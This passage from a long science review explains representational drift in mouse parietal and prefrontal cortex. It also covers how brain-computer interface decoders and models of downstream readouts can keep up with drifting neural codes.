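On the simulated random drift, the rule had to change its weights by 93% a day to do as well as it did on the real data. When the team limited the changes to 10% a day, the rule did worse than chance. Real drift is therefore much easier to follow because it has structure. The required changes may be even smaller in a real brain, where a cortical neuron typically has at least ten times as many inputs as the team had neurons to work with. When the team combined neurons from different mice into an artificial population of 1,238, the required change leveled off at less than 4% a day.

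The error signal is the weak point of this account. In the analysis, a computer supplied the mouse's true position several times a second. Rule and colleagues suggest that the brain has two substitutes: a mismatch between a circuit's estimate and the outside world, and a mismatch between one circuit's prediction and another's activity. A mouse that sees a wall sooner than expected could learn from the first kind of mismatch. The drop of milk at the end of a correct run carries much less information, because it shows only whether the turn was right. Rule and colleagues present the two mismatch signals as a hypothesis for new experiments to test.

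### Readouts that engineers can freeze

Researchers don't know how other brain areas read activity in the parietal cortex, so any decoder they apply to it is a stand-in for the brain's own readout. In a *brain-computer interface*, engineers write the readout themselves. Electrodes record activity from the brain of a person with paralysis, and a software decoder translates it into cursor movements, text or speech. The engineers can hold this decoder fixed and measure how long it keeps working.

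Brain-computer interface studies do not always report how long a fixed decoder keeps working, because most systems update their decoders. With updates, a device can work for years even if its original decoder becomes useless. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) recommends separately reporting how stable the recorded signals are, how well a frozen decoder performs, and how well the system performs with updates.

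Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings*, followed two people who controlled a cursor with frozen decoders. They measured error as the angle between the direction the decoder moved the cursor and the direction of the target. One participant, T11, used a recurrent network over 142 days. His error averaged about 27° for the first three months, when he had good control, and 88° after that, close to the 90° average expected from random movement. The other, T5, used a linear decoder, and his error rose from about 40° in the first week to 59° over the following three weeks.

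In *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025) analyzed 73 of T5's sessions over five years, fitting a linear decoder to one session and testing it on another. They found two kinds of failure. In one, the electrodes' average activity shifts, which pulls the cursor steadily to one side. With sessions one to two weeks apart, this pull was typically about 79% as strong as the user's greatest effort, which makes control almost impossible. Subtracting the new average corrects it.

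In the other kind of failure, the signals change which directions of movement they respond to, and subtracting an average does not help. Wilson and colleagues measured the angle between the weights of decoders fitted at different times. It was typically 41° within a session and 71° after one to two weeks. The share of variation in intended movement that a decoder could explain fell from 39% to 21%, even after the researchers corrected the averages.

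A frozen decoder lasted longer in a handwriting task. In *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Fan, Hahn and colleagues (2023) asked T5, who is paralyzed, to try to write sentences by hand in sessions spread over 403 days. The frozen decoder got about 27% of words wrong on average, compared with 6% for a version that kept updating. The team had trained the frozen decoder on 21 earlier sessions, which should favor combinations of signals that stay stable, as in the all-days decoder for mice. A language model also corrected unlikely words, so these figures overstate the accuracy of the neural readout itself.

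The longest-lasting frozen decoders use electrodes on the surface of the brain. Natraj, Seko and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible regulation of representations on a drifting manifold*, report that a paralyzed man controlled a robotic arm and hand for more than seven months with a fixed decoder designed to allow for day-to-day shifts. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* describes a man with ALS, which destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, who used voice commands for three months without recalibration. Wilson and colleagues note that each surface electrode adds up the activity of many thousands of neurons. This makes the signal steadier but less detailed, so cursor control is generally poorer.

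### Slipping electrodes or drifting neurons?

These lifetimes are a poor measure of representational drift because the electrodes do not keep recording the same cells. Electrodes that penetrate the cortex pick up spikes from whichever neurons are near their tips. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* explains that the tips move slightly relative to the tissue and the cells' surroundings change, so the electrodes can start picking up different signals within days or even hours. *Neural Decoding for Intracortical Brain–Computer Interfaces* adds two other causes, broken electrodes and the tissue's reaction to the implant. It reports that arrays commonly work for one to three years in monkeys and up to five in people.

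Pun and colleagues also list changes that come from the brain or the user, including learning, shifts in neurons' tuning and a different mental strategy for moving the cursor. A decoder's failure does not show which of these caused it.

The most informative test uses a fixed decoder with only those neurons that can be followed from day to day. Ganguly and Carmena (2009) did this in monkeys in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*. With practice, the neurons settled into a stable pattern of activity for controlling the prosthetic device. The monkeys could readily recall this pattern, and it resisted interference from other learning. So motor cortex neurons don't inevitably drift away from a fixed readout, at least when the animal can see the result and learn from it. Motor cortex neurons were also stable in rats that had learned a lever task.

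The failures also did not always build up over time, as they should under drift. T11's frozen decoder briefly recovered 93 days after the first session, and T5's recovered on day 28. A random walk through many dimensions would be unlikely to return so close to its starting point. Such a recovery could happen if an electrode settled back into place or the user went back to an earlier strategy.

Natraj and colleagues found that the average activity pattern for each imagined movement shifted from day to day, while the distances between patterns stayed nearly the same. Electrode movement probably does not explain all of this shift, because a surface electrode that sums thousands of cells should be less sensitive to slight movement than one that records a handful. Some of the shift may have come from the neurons themselves or from the participant's mental state.

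In one respect, brain-computer interfaces underestimate how long a natural readout of the motor cortex would last, because electrodes can slip from one neuron to its neighbor and synapses do not. But their users can see the cursor and correct its course, which keeps a poor decoder usable for longer. The parietal recordings cover only about two weeks, but they are better evidence about drift because the researchers tracked individual cells.

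### Where decoders get their corrections

The usual way to repair a decoder is to interrupt the user for calibration. The computer displays a target, the user tries to move toward it, and the difference between the decoder's output and the correct direction is the error signal.

Current systems need little calibration. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS who used a speech and cursor interface at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months. With a linear decoder, he needed about 2 minutes of calibration each day to gain control of the cursor, and 17 minutes over the whole day. A recurrent network cut these times to under 1 minute and about 9 minutes. The speech decoder kept retraining in the background as he used it, and a later version got 99.2% of words right when he repeated prompted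 sentences.

More than 90% of the electrodes in each array kept detecting spikes throughout. In three of the four arrays, the pattern of which electrodes became more active during speech also stayed similar for more than 18 months. But this pattern only distinguishes speaking from resting, so it could stay the same even if the neurons near an electrode came to respond to different sounds.

A computer can also infer what the user probably meant. Fan and colleagues' handwriting system used a language model to correct the decoder's text after each sentence, then retrained the decoder as if the corrected text were right. Retraining on about ten sentences recovered most of the lost accuracy. In an offline test, the decoder got about 5% of characters wrong when it retrained on the language model's corrections and 19% when it retrained on its own uncorrected output. Most of the improvement therefore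 came from the language model's knowledge of English, which the neural signals did not contain.

When the team in the same experiment froze most of the network and retrained just a linear layer at its input, the error rate rose by only about two percentage points. They infer that the neural patterns had mostly rotated, with some further change that a rotation could not explain.

Wilson and colleagues inferred the user's intentions from the cursor's path. If a cursor moves steadily toward one corner, the user is probably aiming at something there. Their method estimates the likely target at each moment and retrains the decoder on these estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones. They tested it with T5 over a month without giving the decoder the target locations, and it consistently outperformed a frozen decoder that corrected only for shifts in average activity.

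Other methods align the new day's activity with the old, without estimating what the user meant. Karpowicz, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing brain-computer interfaces through alignment of latent dynamics*, first trained a network on how activity in a monkey's motor cortex unfolds over time. On later days, they froze that network and the decoder and retrained only the stages that connect them to the electrodes, until the network's internal activity had nearly the same average and spread as on the first day. The decoder then predicted the force of the monkey's wrist for 95 days without noticeable decline. Similarly, Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024), in *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, aligned recordings from the parietal cortex over 1,106 days in one person and 871 in another.

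Alignment is improving but is far from solved. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroLens*, trained a model on many days of recordings to predict how neural activity would develop. In one part of FALCON, a benchmark for decoding across days, the model more than doubled the score of the next-best method when neither had calibration data from the new day. *Stable Neural Decoding Across Sessions via Task-Conditioned Latent Alignment for Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2026) tested another method on 1,356 pairs of sessions. The method rarely failed outright, but for the median pair the decoder explained only about 24% of the variation in movement.

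Wilson and colleagues compared alignment with inferring the target in a simulation where the code drifted at about the rate they had measured in T5. After 60 days, a frozen decoder took 9.6 seconds to reach a target, compared with 1.5 seconds for one that received the correct answers every day. Neither alignment nor inferring the target worked well when the decoder had to correct for all 60 days of drift at once. With daily updates, inferring the target reduced the time to 1.5 seconds, while alignment took about twice as long and sometimes lost control completely.

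Each alignment introduced a small error, and the next day's alignment built on it. More data slowed the buildup but could not remove existing errors. Inferring the cursor's target could remove them, because the simulated user kept steering back toward it, and those corrections gave the decoder information about the target that the neural activity alone did not provide.

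## How could a brain area keep up with a changing code?

A brain area that receives signals from a drifting population has to keep updating its readout. In the T-maze analysis, Rule and colleagues kept a decoder accurate by correcting it with the mouse's actual position, but a downstream area receives only neural activity, not the true stimulus. Micou and O'Leary point out that this activity is ambiguous, because it can change when either the code or the world changes.

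Suppose neuron A fires when a mouse sees a certain light, neuron B fires when it hears a certain tone, and the two have never fired together until today. B may have drifted and now respond to the light, in which case a downstream area should start treating B's activity as a sign of the light. Or the light and the tone may now occur together, in which case the downstream area should keep its readout as it is. A and B behave identically in both cases, but other neurons can help distinguish them. If twenty other tone neurons also start firing with A, the world has probably changed, since they are unlikely to have all drifted to the same new tuning overnight. If only B does, B has probably drifted. The proposals below all depend on this redundancy among neurons.

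### A readout that retrains itself

Rule and O'Leary (2022), in *Self-healing codes*, simulated 100 neurons that encode an animal's position on a circular track. These neurons receive reliable signals about position, but the connections carrying them change randomly from day to day, so the neurons' preferred places change too. A downstream readout neuron receives input from all 100 and initially fires at one place. Rule and O'Leary tested what happened to this readout neuron as they added more mechanisms.

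With fixed connections, the readout neuron fired less and less at the right place but did not start firing at the wrong one. The neuron responds strongly only when many of its inputs are active together, and random drift breaks up the group of inputs active at the right place without creating a similar group for another place.

Real neurons counteract such a decline through *homeostatic plasticity*, which keeps a neuron's activity near a target level. When Rule and O'Leary added it to their model, the readout neuron became more sensitive as its input weakened, which compensated for small amounts of drift. Eventually, though, nothing remained of the original group of inputs. Some other place then happened to drive the neuron slightly more than the rest, and homeostasis amplified that small difference until the neuron fired at a normal rate in the wrong place.

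Hebbian learning can prevent this if it acts while the original response still exists. The model's rule for the connection from input neuron i is

change in wᵢ ∝ δ × (average of xᵢy − wᵢ) − ρwᵢ

where xᵢ is the input neuron's activity, y is the readout neuron's own activity, and ρ is a slow decay. The factor δ measures how far the readout neuron's activity has fallen below its usual range of variation, so the connections change mainly when drift has weakened the response.

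Suppose a readout neuron fires in the middle of a corridor because five input neurons, A to E, all fire there. Overnight, E's preferred place moves to the end of the corridor, and another neuron, F, starts firing in the middle. A to D still drive the readout neuron in the middle, though more weakly than before. F is now active whenever the readout neuron is, so its connection to the readout neuron strengthens. E is active mostly when the readout neuron is quiet, so its connection weakens. After all five original inputs have been replaced this way, the readout neuron still fires in the middle, even though none of them do. If all five had moved on the same night, the readout neuron would have stopped firing in the middle, and the new inputs' connections could not have strengthened this way.

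In the simulation, the rule ran each time five of the 100 input neurons had changed. The readout neuron kept its preferred place while the whole input population changed twice. The rule did less well over longer periods. Hebbian learning favors the places that cause the most variation in the input, so the preferred places of a population of readout neurons gradually clustered around a few locations. Competition between the readout neurons kept their preferred places spread out, but then noise could make two neurons swap preferred places.

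Finally, Rule and O'Leary added feedback among the readout neurons. Neurons for neighboring places normally fire together, and the connections between them can store this pattern. Suppose drift has corrupted the input, so that the readout neurons for 10, 11 and 13 cm fire, the one for 12 cm stays silent, and the one for 50 cm fires by mistake. Feedback activates the silent neuron and quiets the stray one. The Hebbian rule then trains the incoming connections on this corrected pattern. With either of the two forms of feedback they tried, the readout remained stable while the input population turned over about ten times.

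That stability comes partly from the model's assumption that the connections among the readout neurons never change. Rule and O'Leary defend this assumption by pointing to areas where tuning seems stable, such as the striatum and the motor cortex. The model therefore explains how a stable area could keep reading a drifting area's code, but not how two drifting areas could keep reading each other's.

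To estimate how long such readouts might last, they fitted the model's drift to data from three of the T-maze mice. The similarity of a neuron's tuning across days decayed with time constants of 57, 23 and 54 days. Assuming one round of repair a day, the simulated readout lasted about 10 days with fixed connections, a few months with Hebbian learning and homeostasis, and over a year with a stable internal model. These figures are rough because the simulation has 100 idealized inputs, whereas a cortical neuron has thousands of real ones, and because nobody knows how often the brain makes such repairs, if at all.

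### Memories that exchange neurons

Position varies continuously, but many memories are of separate items, such as a particular person or event. In a common model, each item corresponds to an *assembly*, a group of strongly interconnected neurons. Activating some of these neurons activates the rest, so part of a memory can bring back the whole. Kalle Kossio and colleagues proposed in 2021 that assemblies drift by gradually exchanging neurons with one another. *Purely STDP-based assembly dynamics* (Manz and Memmesheimer, 2023) describes and extends this model.

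Assemblies exchange neurons because neurons fire partly at random, which makes the connections between them fluctuate. Occasionally, a neuron loses its links to its own assembly and forms links to another. Once it fires along with its new partners, Hebbian learning strengthens those links. Hebbian learning can also preserve what the assembly does. If the assembly drives an output neuron, the new member fires at about the same time as that neuron, so a connection between them can strengthen too. By the time the last original member leaves, its replacements already drive the output neuron.

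An assembly can therefore keep its identity even if none of its January neurons remain in June. Its membership changes so little from one day to the next that it is always clear which assembly is which.

This works only within a certain range of noise. In Manz and Memmesheimer's simulations of 72 neurons, assemblies stayed fixed at a learning rate of 0.1. At 0.145, they drifted until their membership had completely changed. If the rate is much too high, assemblies never form. Manz and Memmesheimer also found a gentler way for assemblies to drift, in which a neuron whose spontaneous firing drops for a while can belong to two assemblies at once, then leaves one of them at random when its firing recovers.

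The 2021 model kept assemblies from growing without limit by relying on homeostasis much faster than any found in experiments. Manz and Memmesheimer removed this requirement. In their version, spikes in a large assembly are less precisely timed, and imprecise timing weakens connections, which stops the growth.

Changes in excitability can also alter which neurons belong to an assembly. *Drift of neural ensembles driven by slow fluctuations of intrinsic excitability* reports that connections among earlier members tend to weaken as newly excitable neurons join.

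Assemblies are easier to maintain than a code for position because they respond in an all-or-nothing way. A neuron that fires with an assembly belongs to it, and small errors disappear each time the whole group activates. In a code for position, a neuron can be off by two centimeters without its firing making the error obvious.

### Working out the new code from correlations

Micou and O'Leary asked how well a decoder could do without biological limits on its calculations. Their simulated neurons respond to the direction and strength of a stimulus, and each neuron has a preferred direction. On the first day, the decoder receives the true stimuli and uses them to estimate every neuron's preferred direction. After that, it receives only the neurons' activity.

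Each day, the decoder chooses the set of preferred directions θ that maximizes

log g(today's activity, θ) + Σᵢ log f(θᵢ, yesterday's estimate of θᵢ)

The first term measures how well θ explains today's correlations. Neurons with similar preferred directions tend to fire together, so the correlation between two neurons indicates the angle between their preferred directions. The second term adds up, over all neurons, how plausible it is that each neuron's preferred direction shifted from yesterday's estimate to the new value in one day.

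The second term is needed because correlations show only how neurons are tuned relative to one another. Suppose today's correlations show that neurons A and B are 30° apart, B and C are 60° apart, and A and C are 90° apart. Preferred directions of 0°, 30° and 90° would fit perfectly, but so would 40°, 70° and 130°, or the mirror image 0°, −30° and −90°. If yesterday's estimates were 2°, 25° and 94°, the first set is by far the most plausible.

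Using yesterday's estimate doesn't remove the problem entirely. Suppose 100 neurons each drift independently by about 10° a day. Their movements mostly cancel, but the population as a whole still rotates by about 10°/√100, or 1°, a day. The correlations don't reveal this rotation, so the best estimate is that it was zero. After 100 days, these rotations typically add up to an error of about 10°.

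The decoder also has to assume how often each stimulus occurs, because the expected correlations depend on it. In the simulation, every direction is equally common every day. If an animal spent a day facing mostly north, the correlations would change even if no neuron had drifted. A decoder that still assumed all directions were equally common could treat this change as drift and retune neurons that had not changed.

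### Gradual drift and sudden jumps

How easily a decoder can follow drift depends on how individual neurons change. Micou and O'Leary compared gradual drift, in which every neuron's preference shifts a little each day, with sudden drift, in which a few neurons jump to a random new preference each day and the rest stay the same. They matched the two so that a fixed decoder came close to chance after the same expected number of days. If that takes ten days, either every neuron's preference shifts by roughly 45° a day or about a quarter of the neurons jump each day.

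With little noise, the adaptive decoder followed both kinds of drift accurately on the first day. As noise increased, it made larger errors under gradual drift, because a small change in tuning is harder to distinguish from a chance fluctuation in the correlations than a large jump is.

Sudden drift also leaves most neurons unchanged, so the decoder can use them as a reference. It ranks the neurons by how well their activity fits the previous day's estimates, sets aside the worst-fitting ones, and estimates their new preferences from their correlations with the rest. The unchanged neurons fix the overall orientation, so the population can't slowly rotate undetected, as it can under gradual drift.

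In both cases, the adaptive decoder remained accurate long after a fixed one had fallen to chance. Its errors still built up, since each day's estimate starts from the previous day's. Larger populations delayed this buildup because the number of correlations between pairs of neurons grows much faster than the number of preferences to estimate. Ten neurons form 45 pairs, while 100 form 4,950. Extra neurons helped more under sudden drift, because the decoder handles a neuron whose tuning it has estimated wrongly just like one whose tuning has jumped, and can correct the error on a later day.

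Sudden drift kept its advantage when the researchers matched the two kinds of drift by how much they harmed a fixed decoder on the first day, although this meant that sudden drift scrambled the code sooner. But the decoder in each simulation was given the kind and speed of drift in advance. A brain area would have to learn this information or have it built in.

Real neurons seem to drift both suddenly and gradually. To estimate how much of each occurs, Micou and O'Leary took pairs of neurons whose activity was strongly correlated in one session and looked at how correlated they had been in earlier ones. Under sudden drift, these pairs form two groups from the start: those that were already correlated and those that were not. Under gradual drift, the second group separates from the first only over several days. They fitted a mixture of the two patterns to the T-maze recordings and to Marks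 and Goard's recordings of mice watching movies. In the fit, sudden drift accounted for about 74% of the change in the parietal cortex and 58% in the visual cortex, with standard errors of about 8 percentage points.

The parietal cortex drifts faster, so this result fits the researchers' prediction that jumps should be more common where drift is fast and harder to follow. The support is weak because the difference between the two areas was not statistically significant (p = 0.127), the mice were doing different things, and the visual recordings were a week apart, so many small steps could look like one jump. Micou and O'Leary call the result preliminary.

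Jumps would not show that the brain has arranged its drift to be readable, either. In Rule and O'Leary's model of drift, connections change gradually, but a neuron's preferred place stays the same for a long time and then moves abruptly. The neuron fires only where its input is strongest, so a slowly growing second peak has little effect until it overtakes the first. Goedeke, Klos and colleagues (2022) likewise report that neurons in drifting assemblies stay in one assembly for long periods and then switch quickly. Thresholds and competition would produce jumps whether or not any other area benefited.

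It is also unclear whether a realistic readout would benefit from jumps. Rule and O'Leary tested several styles of drift, including one in which neurons changed one at a time and another in which they all changed gradually, and their readout deteriorated at the same rate in each. One likely reason is that Hebbian learning, unlike Micou and O'Leary's decoder, doesn't separate the neurons that jumped from those that stayed. If so, the brain would need a more selective form of plasticity to exploit jumps, and nobody has yet identified one.

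### Is there evidence that brains do this?

There is reasonable evidence for the mechanisms this would require. Hebbian and homeostatic plasticity are both well established. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* pairs its goggles experiment with a network model, which suggests that Hebbian learning normally counteracts random changes in synapses and so stabilizes the neurons' preferences. When researchers killed sound-responsive neurons in the auditory cortex, other neurons took on tuning similar to that of the lost ones within days. But both results concern how a population maintains its own code, and a downstream area might not do anything similar.

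A direct test would need recordings over the same weeks from both a drifting population and the neurons that read it. Micou and O'Leary call for this experiment. If Rule and O'Leary are right, a readout neuron should strengthen its connection to an input neuron after the two begin firing together, even when the animal receives no feedback about its performance. The connection should also change faster when the readout neuron's activity has fallen below its usual range. Rule and O'Leary acknowledge that the link between homeostasis and learning speed still needs experimental confirmation.

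*Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* comes closest to providing the right kind of data. The four areas it studied drifted together, with time constants between 9.1 and 9.9 sessions, which might happen if each area kept adjusting to the others. But a common cause could produce the same pattern, and the study did not identify which neurons send signals to which. None of the four areas was stable, which also fits poorly with the idea that a stable area reads a drifting one.

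The brain may not need to track drift without feedback. In Haimerl and Machens's model, the neurons in a circuit compensate for one another's changes, so a fixed readout keeps working. Statistical learning might also keep the relations between activity patterns stable. And an animal that practices a task gets at least some feedback from its mistakes.

Feedback and self-correction could also work together. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* simulates a network that tracks, without feedback, the main patterns of shared activity in a population. The network uses an error signal only to learn how those patterns relate to the desired output. With 100 neurons and three main patterns, the error signal has to set three weights instead of 100. Learning was faster and less affected by unreliable feedback than with methods that adjusted every weight.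 This would suit a mouse in a maze, which gets little feedback. But the rule for using the error requires information that a single synapse would not have, so the study presents the rule as an abstract description of what a circuit might do.

### When tracking fails

All of these schemes need the old code and the new one to overlap. If too much changes between repairs, the readout has nothing reliable to learn from. With one of Rule and O'Leary's two forms of feedback, the readout stayed stable when it was repaired after every 5% change in the code, but it failed when about a quarter of the code changed between repairs. With the other form, the readout degraded more gradually, and its error settled at a higher level under moderate drift.

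Long breaks from a task are risky for the same reason. The simulated repairs cycle through every place on the track, so an animal would have to revisit those places or reactivate the same patterns during rest or sleep. Drift continues during a break, since the activity of hippocampal neurons changes even when a mouse stays in its cage. To test whether the brain relies on replay to keep its readouts current, an experimenter could keep trained mice away from a maze for several weeks and disrupt replay of the task in half of them. If it does, those mice should make more mistakes on their first few runs, and the mice whose codes had drifted furthest should do worst. If both groups performed equally well, that would suggest the readout had survived some other way.

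Small populations fail sooner because they have too few stable neurons to compensate for the ones that have changed. Noise also causes earlier failure, and can even make adaptation harmful. At very high noise levels, Micou and O'Leary's decoder for sudden drift did worse than a decoder that never changed, because it kept retuning neurons that had not changed. Random changes in the readout's own connections also make it harder to keep up. Rule and O'Leary's readouts with an internal model tolerated such changes up to about 8% per time step, and those without one tolerated less.

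### Errors that leave no trace

A readout could detect some of its own errors. When drift weakens a readout neuron's input, its activity falls below the usual range, and in Rule and O'Leary's model that drop triggers the repair. A neuron whose correlations no longer match its estimated tuning can also be detected, if most of the others still match theirs.

Other errors produce no such signal. A readout neuron still fires at a normal rate after homeostasis has shifted its tuning to the wrong location, and two readout neurons that have swapped preferred locations are together as active as before. In the simulation with homeostasis alone, the readout population lost its original tuning completely, yet an analysis of its activity still recovered the circular shape of the track. An experimenter who checked only firing rates and the similarity between activity patterns would have concluded that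 the readout was intact.

How easily a readout shifts depends on the shape of what the neurons encode. On a circular track, the whole readout can rotate slightly each day while every neuron keeps the correct relation to its neighbors. Even Rule and O'Leary's readouts with an internal model gradually rotated. They did not rotate in a simulated T-maze, because a T can't be shifted slightly and still match itself. The readout could in principle swap the left and right arms, but many neurons would have to switch sides between one update and the next.

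When a readout is wrong but consistent with itself, only information from outside the code can reveal the error. On the circular track, that information would be a landmark in an unexpected place. In the T-maze, it would be the lack of milk after the mouse turned the wrong way.

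## Are goal and value signals in the prefrontal cortex stable over weeks?

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, contains neurons whose activity depends on where a reward is or how much reward the animal expects. In the longest recordings so far, these neurons drift noticeably less than those in the parietal cortex. But the experiments also differ in which cells researchers tracked and what the animals were doing, so the brain area may not be the only reason for the difference.

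In this research, a goal is the rewarded place on the current trial, such as the left arm of a maze. Value is how much reward a cue or an option predicts. Some laboratories measure it as the chance of a reward, some as the reward's size, and some by which of two drinks an animal prefers. Neither term refers to the animal's overall aim. A hungry mouse wants food on every trial, but its goal in this sense switches between left and right. Similarly, an odor that always comes before a drink keeps a value of 100%, measured as a probability, even after the mouse has drunk its fill. A goal or value signal is stable if neurons keep distinguishing the same places or cues in the same way, even if the animal's motives change.

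### Two smells and two arms

The most detailed test of a goal signal comes from *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules*. Mice sniffed vanilla or coconut in the central stem of an M-shaped maze. Vanilla meant a food pellet was waiting at the end of the left arm, and coconut meant the right arm. Eight mice that had already learned this ran about 40 trials per session. The researchers imaged their medial prefrontal cortex on 13 days over 24 days, using a microscope and a thin lens implanted in the brain. The calcium sensor was mainly in layer 5, a deep layer whose neurons send signals to many other parts of the brain.

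About 48% of the neurons, an average of 63 per mouse, were active on every recording day, and most of the analysis concerns these. The team gave each neuron a side index from −1 (active only on left-arm trials) to 1 (active only on right-arm trials). The indices on the first and last days had a correlation of 0.81.

The researchers then trained a decoder on the first day's activity in the central stem. It could still predict which arm the mouse would choose on the last day, and its accuracy did not decline significantly over the 24 days. About 15 neurons chosen at random from the group were enough to predict roughly 80% of choices correctly throughout this period, compared with 50% by guessing. The decoder also worked using only the part of the stem where left and right runs had not yet separated, so it did not depend on the mouse already being on a different path. But a mouse might still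 hold its head or body differently before a left turn, and a neuron that responded to this posture would look like one that signaled the goal.

The neurons were also tuned to places along each path, and this tuning drifted slowly. Its correlation with day 1 fell by about 0.006 a day, to about 0.5 on day 24. That is a decline of about 0.14 over 23 days, so the correlation must have started at around 0.64. Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1 was therefore present at the start and probably comes from noise rather than drift. By this estimate, the neurons kept almost 80% of their initial similarity, compared with only about half if they had drifted at the rate seen in the figure-8 maze experiment. The comparison is rough because that experiment did not restrict its analysis to cells active in every session.

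Six of the mice later learned the opposite rule, in which vanilla meant right and coconut meant left, and then relearned the original one. They mastered the original rule again 29 to 68 days after their last recording under it. The decoder trained before the first switch could still tell left-arm runs from right-arm runs under both rules. If the neurons had been following the smell, the decoder would have predicted the wrong arm under the opposite rule, so the activity followed where the mouse went. But for this test the decoder used the entire run to the reward, including the side arms, so it may have succeeded partly by detecting which arm the mouse was already in.

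### How much of the stable code concerns the goal?

The stable activity mostly encoded position. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted each neuron's activity from the mouse's position along the path, its running speed and which arm was its goal. Together these explained about 13% of the variation in activity on the first day, and position explained by far the most. Position significantly influenced 68% of the cells, speed 42% and goal location only 26%. A neuron that fires halfway along either arm can have stable tuning without distinguishing between the goals. The goal's small contribution did not change significantly over the 24 days, so the experiment gives some evidence for a stable goal signal, but less than the stability of the whole population might suggest.

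Analyzing only cells that were active every day also favors a finding of stability. Suppose 100 neurons distinguish left from right on day 1, and by day 24 half have fallen silent while the rest are unchanged. An analysis limited to neurons that were active throughout would include only the unchanged half and find no drift. The researchers acknowledge that cells they could not match across days might have changed their tuning. When they compared only two days, a week apart, they could include about 950 cells instead of about 500, and a decoder trained on the first day still worked on the second. However, this comparison still excluded cells that were not active on both days.

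A downstream brain area could in principle ignore the cells that come and go, since 15 lasting ones carry enough information. But the researchers identified the lasting cells after seeing all 13 days of data. On day 1, a brain area would have to give weight to every informative neuron or have some way to identify the ones that would last.

The goal signal was also less stable while the mice were learning. Shabani, Muysers and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of task representations and replay in mouse medial prefrontal cortex*, analyzed recordings from four mice in the same project over up to eight weeks, starting with their first visits to the maze. They distinguished neurons tuned to a place in one arm from neurons tuned to the same stage of a run in both arms. The population carried information about the goal arm both before and after the mice mastered the task. But the neurons specific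 to one arm largely changed their tuning in between, while those tuned to a stage of the run were more stable. A few of the stage-tuned neurons had the same preferred place as when the mice explored the maze without a task.

Many goal neurons identified early in training would therefore have had different tuning a few weeks later. Some of this change may come from changes in behavior. The mice strongly preferred the left arm at first, and more neurons had preferred places on left-arm runs than on right-arm runs. Both biases disappeared with learning. With only four mice, it is hard to separate the effect of learning the rule from the effect of visiting the right arm more often.

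Learning seems to stabilize the position code as well. In *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules*, tuning changed more over four days in mice still performing at chance than in mice that knew the task. The difference remained when the researchers compared runs of similar duration, so erratic early runs are a less likely explanation. They could not rule out that the code settles as a maze becomes familiar, whether or not the mouse learns a rule.

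### Value over five days and over forty weeks

*A stable, distributed code for cue value in mouse cortex* (Ottenheimer, Hjort and colleagues, 2023) provides much more evidence that the code is distributed than that it is stable. Mice learned two sets of three odors. In each set, one odor always came before a reward, one did so half the time and one never did. The mice licked more in anticipation after odors that were more likely to be followed by a reward.

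To look for value signals, the team recorded 5,332 neurons from five mice in areas that included the prefrontal, motor and olfactory cortex. They called a neuron a value cell if the sequence 1, 0.5 and 0 in both sets described its response to the six odors better than any of 152 rearrangements or various simpler patterns. About 14% of the neurons that responded to odors were value cells, which were about equally common in most areas. Because licking also increases with value, the researchers used a model to separate responses to odors from activity linked to licking. They caution that a signal this widespread might instead reflect something that accompanies value, such as motivation or arousal.

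The team could not test stability with these recordings, because they had not followed the same neurons from day to day. To do that, they filmed eight other mice through a microscope and tracked 371 neurons in the prelimbic area, part of the medial prefrontal cortex, over three training sessions. For the mice that learned both sets of odors, the third session with the first set fell on the fifth day of training. In each session, a neuron's activity resembled its own activity in the previous session more than it resembled the activity of other neurons. A model fitted to the third session also predicted activity in the earlier ones better than chance.

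Five days is too short to say much about drift over weeks. Above-chance performance shows that some of the code survived but not how much was lost. The mice were also still learning during the first session, when the number of neurons that responded to the odors more than doubled. More of the filmed neurons responded only to the odors that guaranteed a reward than gave a graded response to all three levels. Much of what persisted may therefore have been a signal that reward was certain rather than a graded signal of value. Ottenheimer and colleagues note that some earlier studies of the prefrontal cortex reported codes that change over time, while others reported stable ones.

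Much longer recordings exist for the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes. *The representation of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex is longitudinally stable* (2024) reports recordings of individual neurons for up to 40 weeks in mice that chose between two juices. In this kind of task, described in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, two odors reach the mouse at once, one from each side. The identity of each odor indicates the flavor on offer, and its concentration indicates the amount. Researchers vary the amounts to find the ratio at which the mouse is indifferent between the two juices.

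Suppose a mouse likes one drop of juice A as much as two drops of juice B. If it is offered one drop of A or three drops of B, it should usually choose B, because the offer of A is worth 2 drops of B and the offer of B is worth 3. Some orbitofrontal neurons track the value of one particular option, such as 2 for A. Others track the value of whichever option the mouse chooses, which is 3 if it chooses B. A third group responds only to which option it chooses. Value in this sense depends on the animal's own preferences, so it captures more than the probability of a reward.

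For every neuron and every pair of sessions, the 2024 study tested whether the neuron encoded the same variable in both sessions. It also compared the neuron's activity profiles using *cosine similarity*, which treats each profile as an arrow and measures the angle between the two. It found high stability and modest drift, and estimated that this drift would not scramble the circuit within the animal's lifetime.

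Cosine similarity can make neurons look more stable than they are. If a neuron's responses to three offers change from (2, 4, 6) to (1, 2, 3), the similarity is 1, although the neuron now fires half as much. If they change from (5, 6, 7) to (7, 6, 5), the preference has reversed, but the similarity is still 0.96 because the baseline is high. Checking whether the neuron encodes the same variable helps, but a neuron with a reversed preference could still pass if the check ignored the direction of the response. The estimate for a lifetime also assumes that drift continues at the measured rate. Even so, 40 weeks is several times longer than any of the parietal recordings, so a code that drifted as fast as the parietal one would have had plenty of time to change completely.

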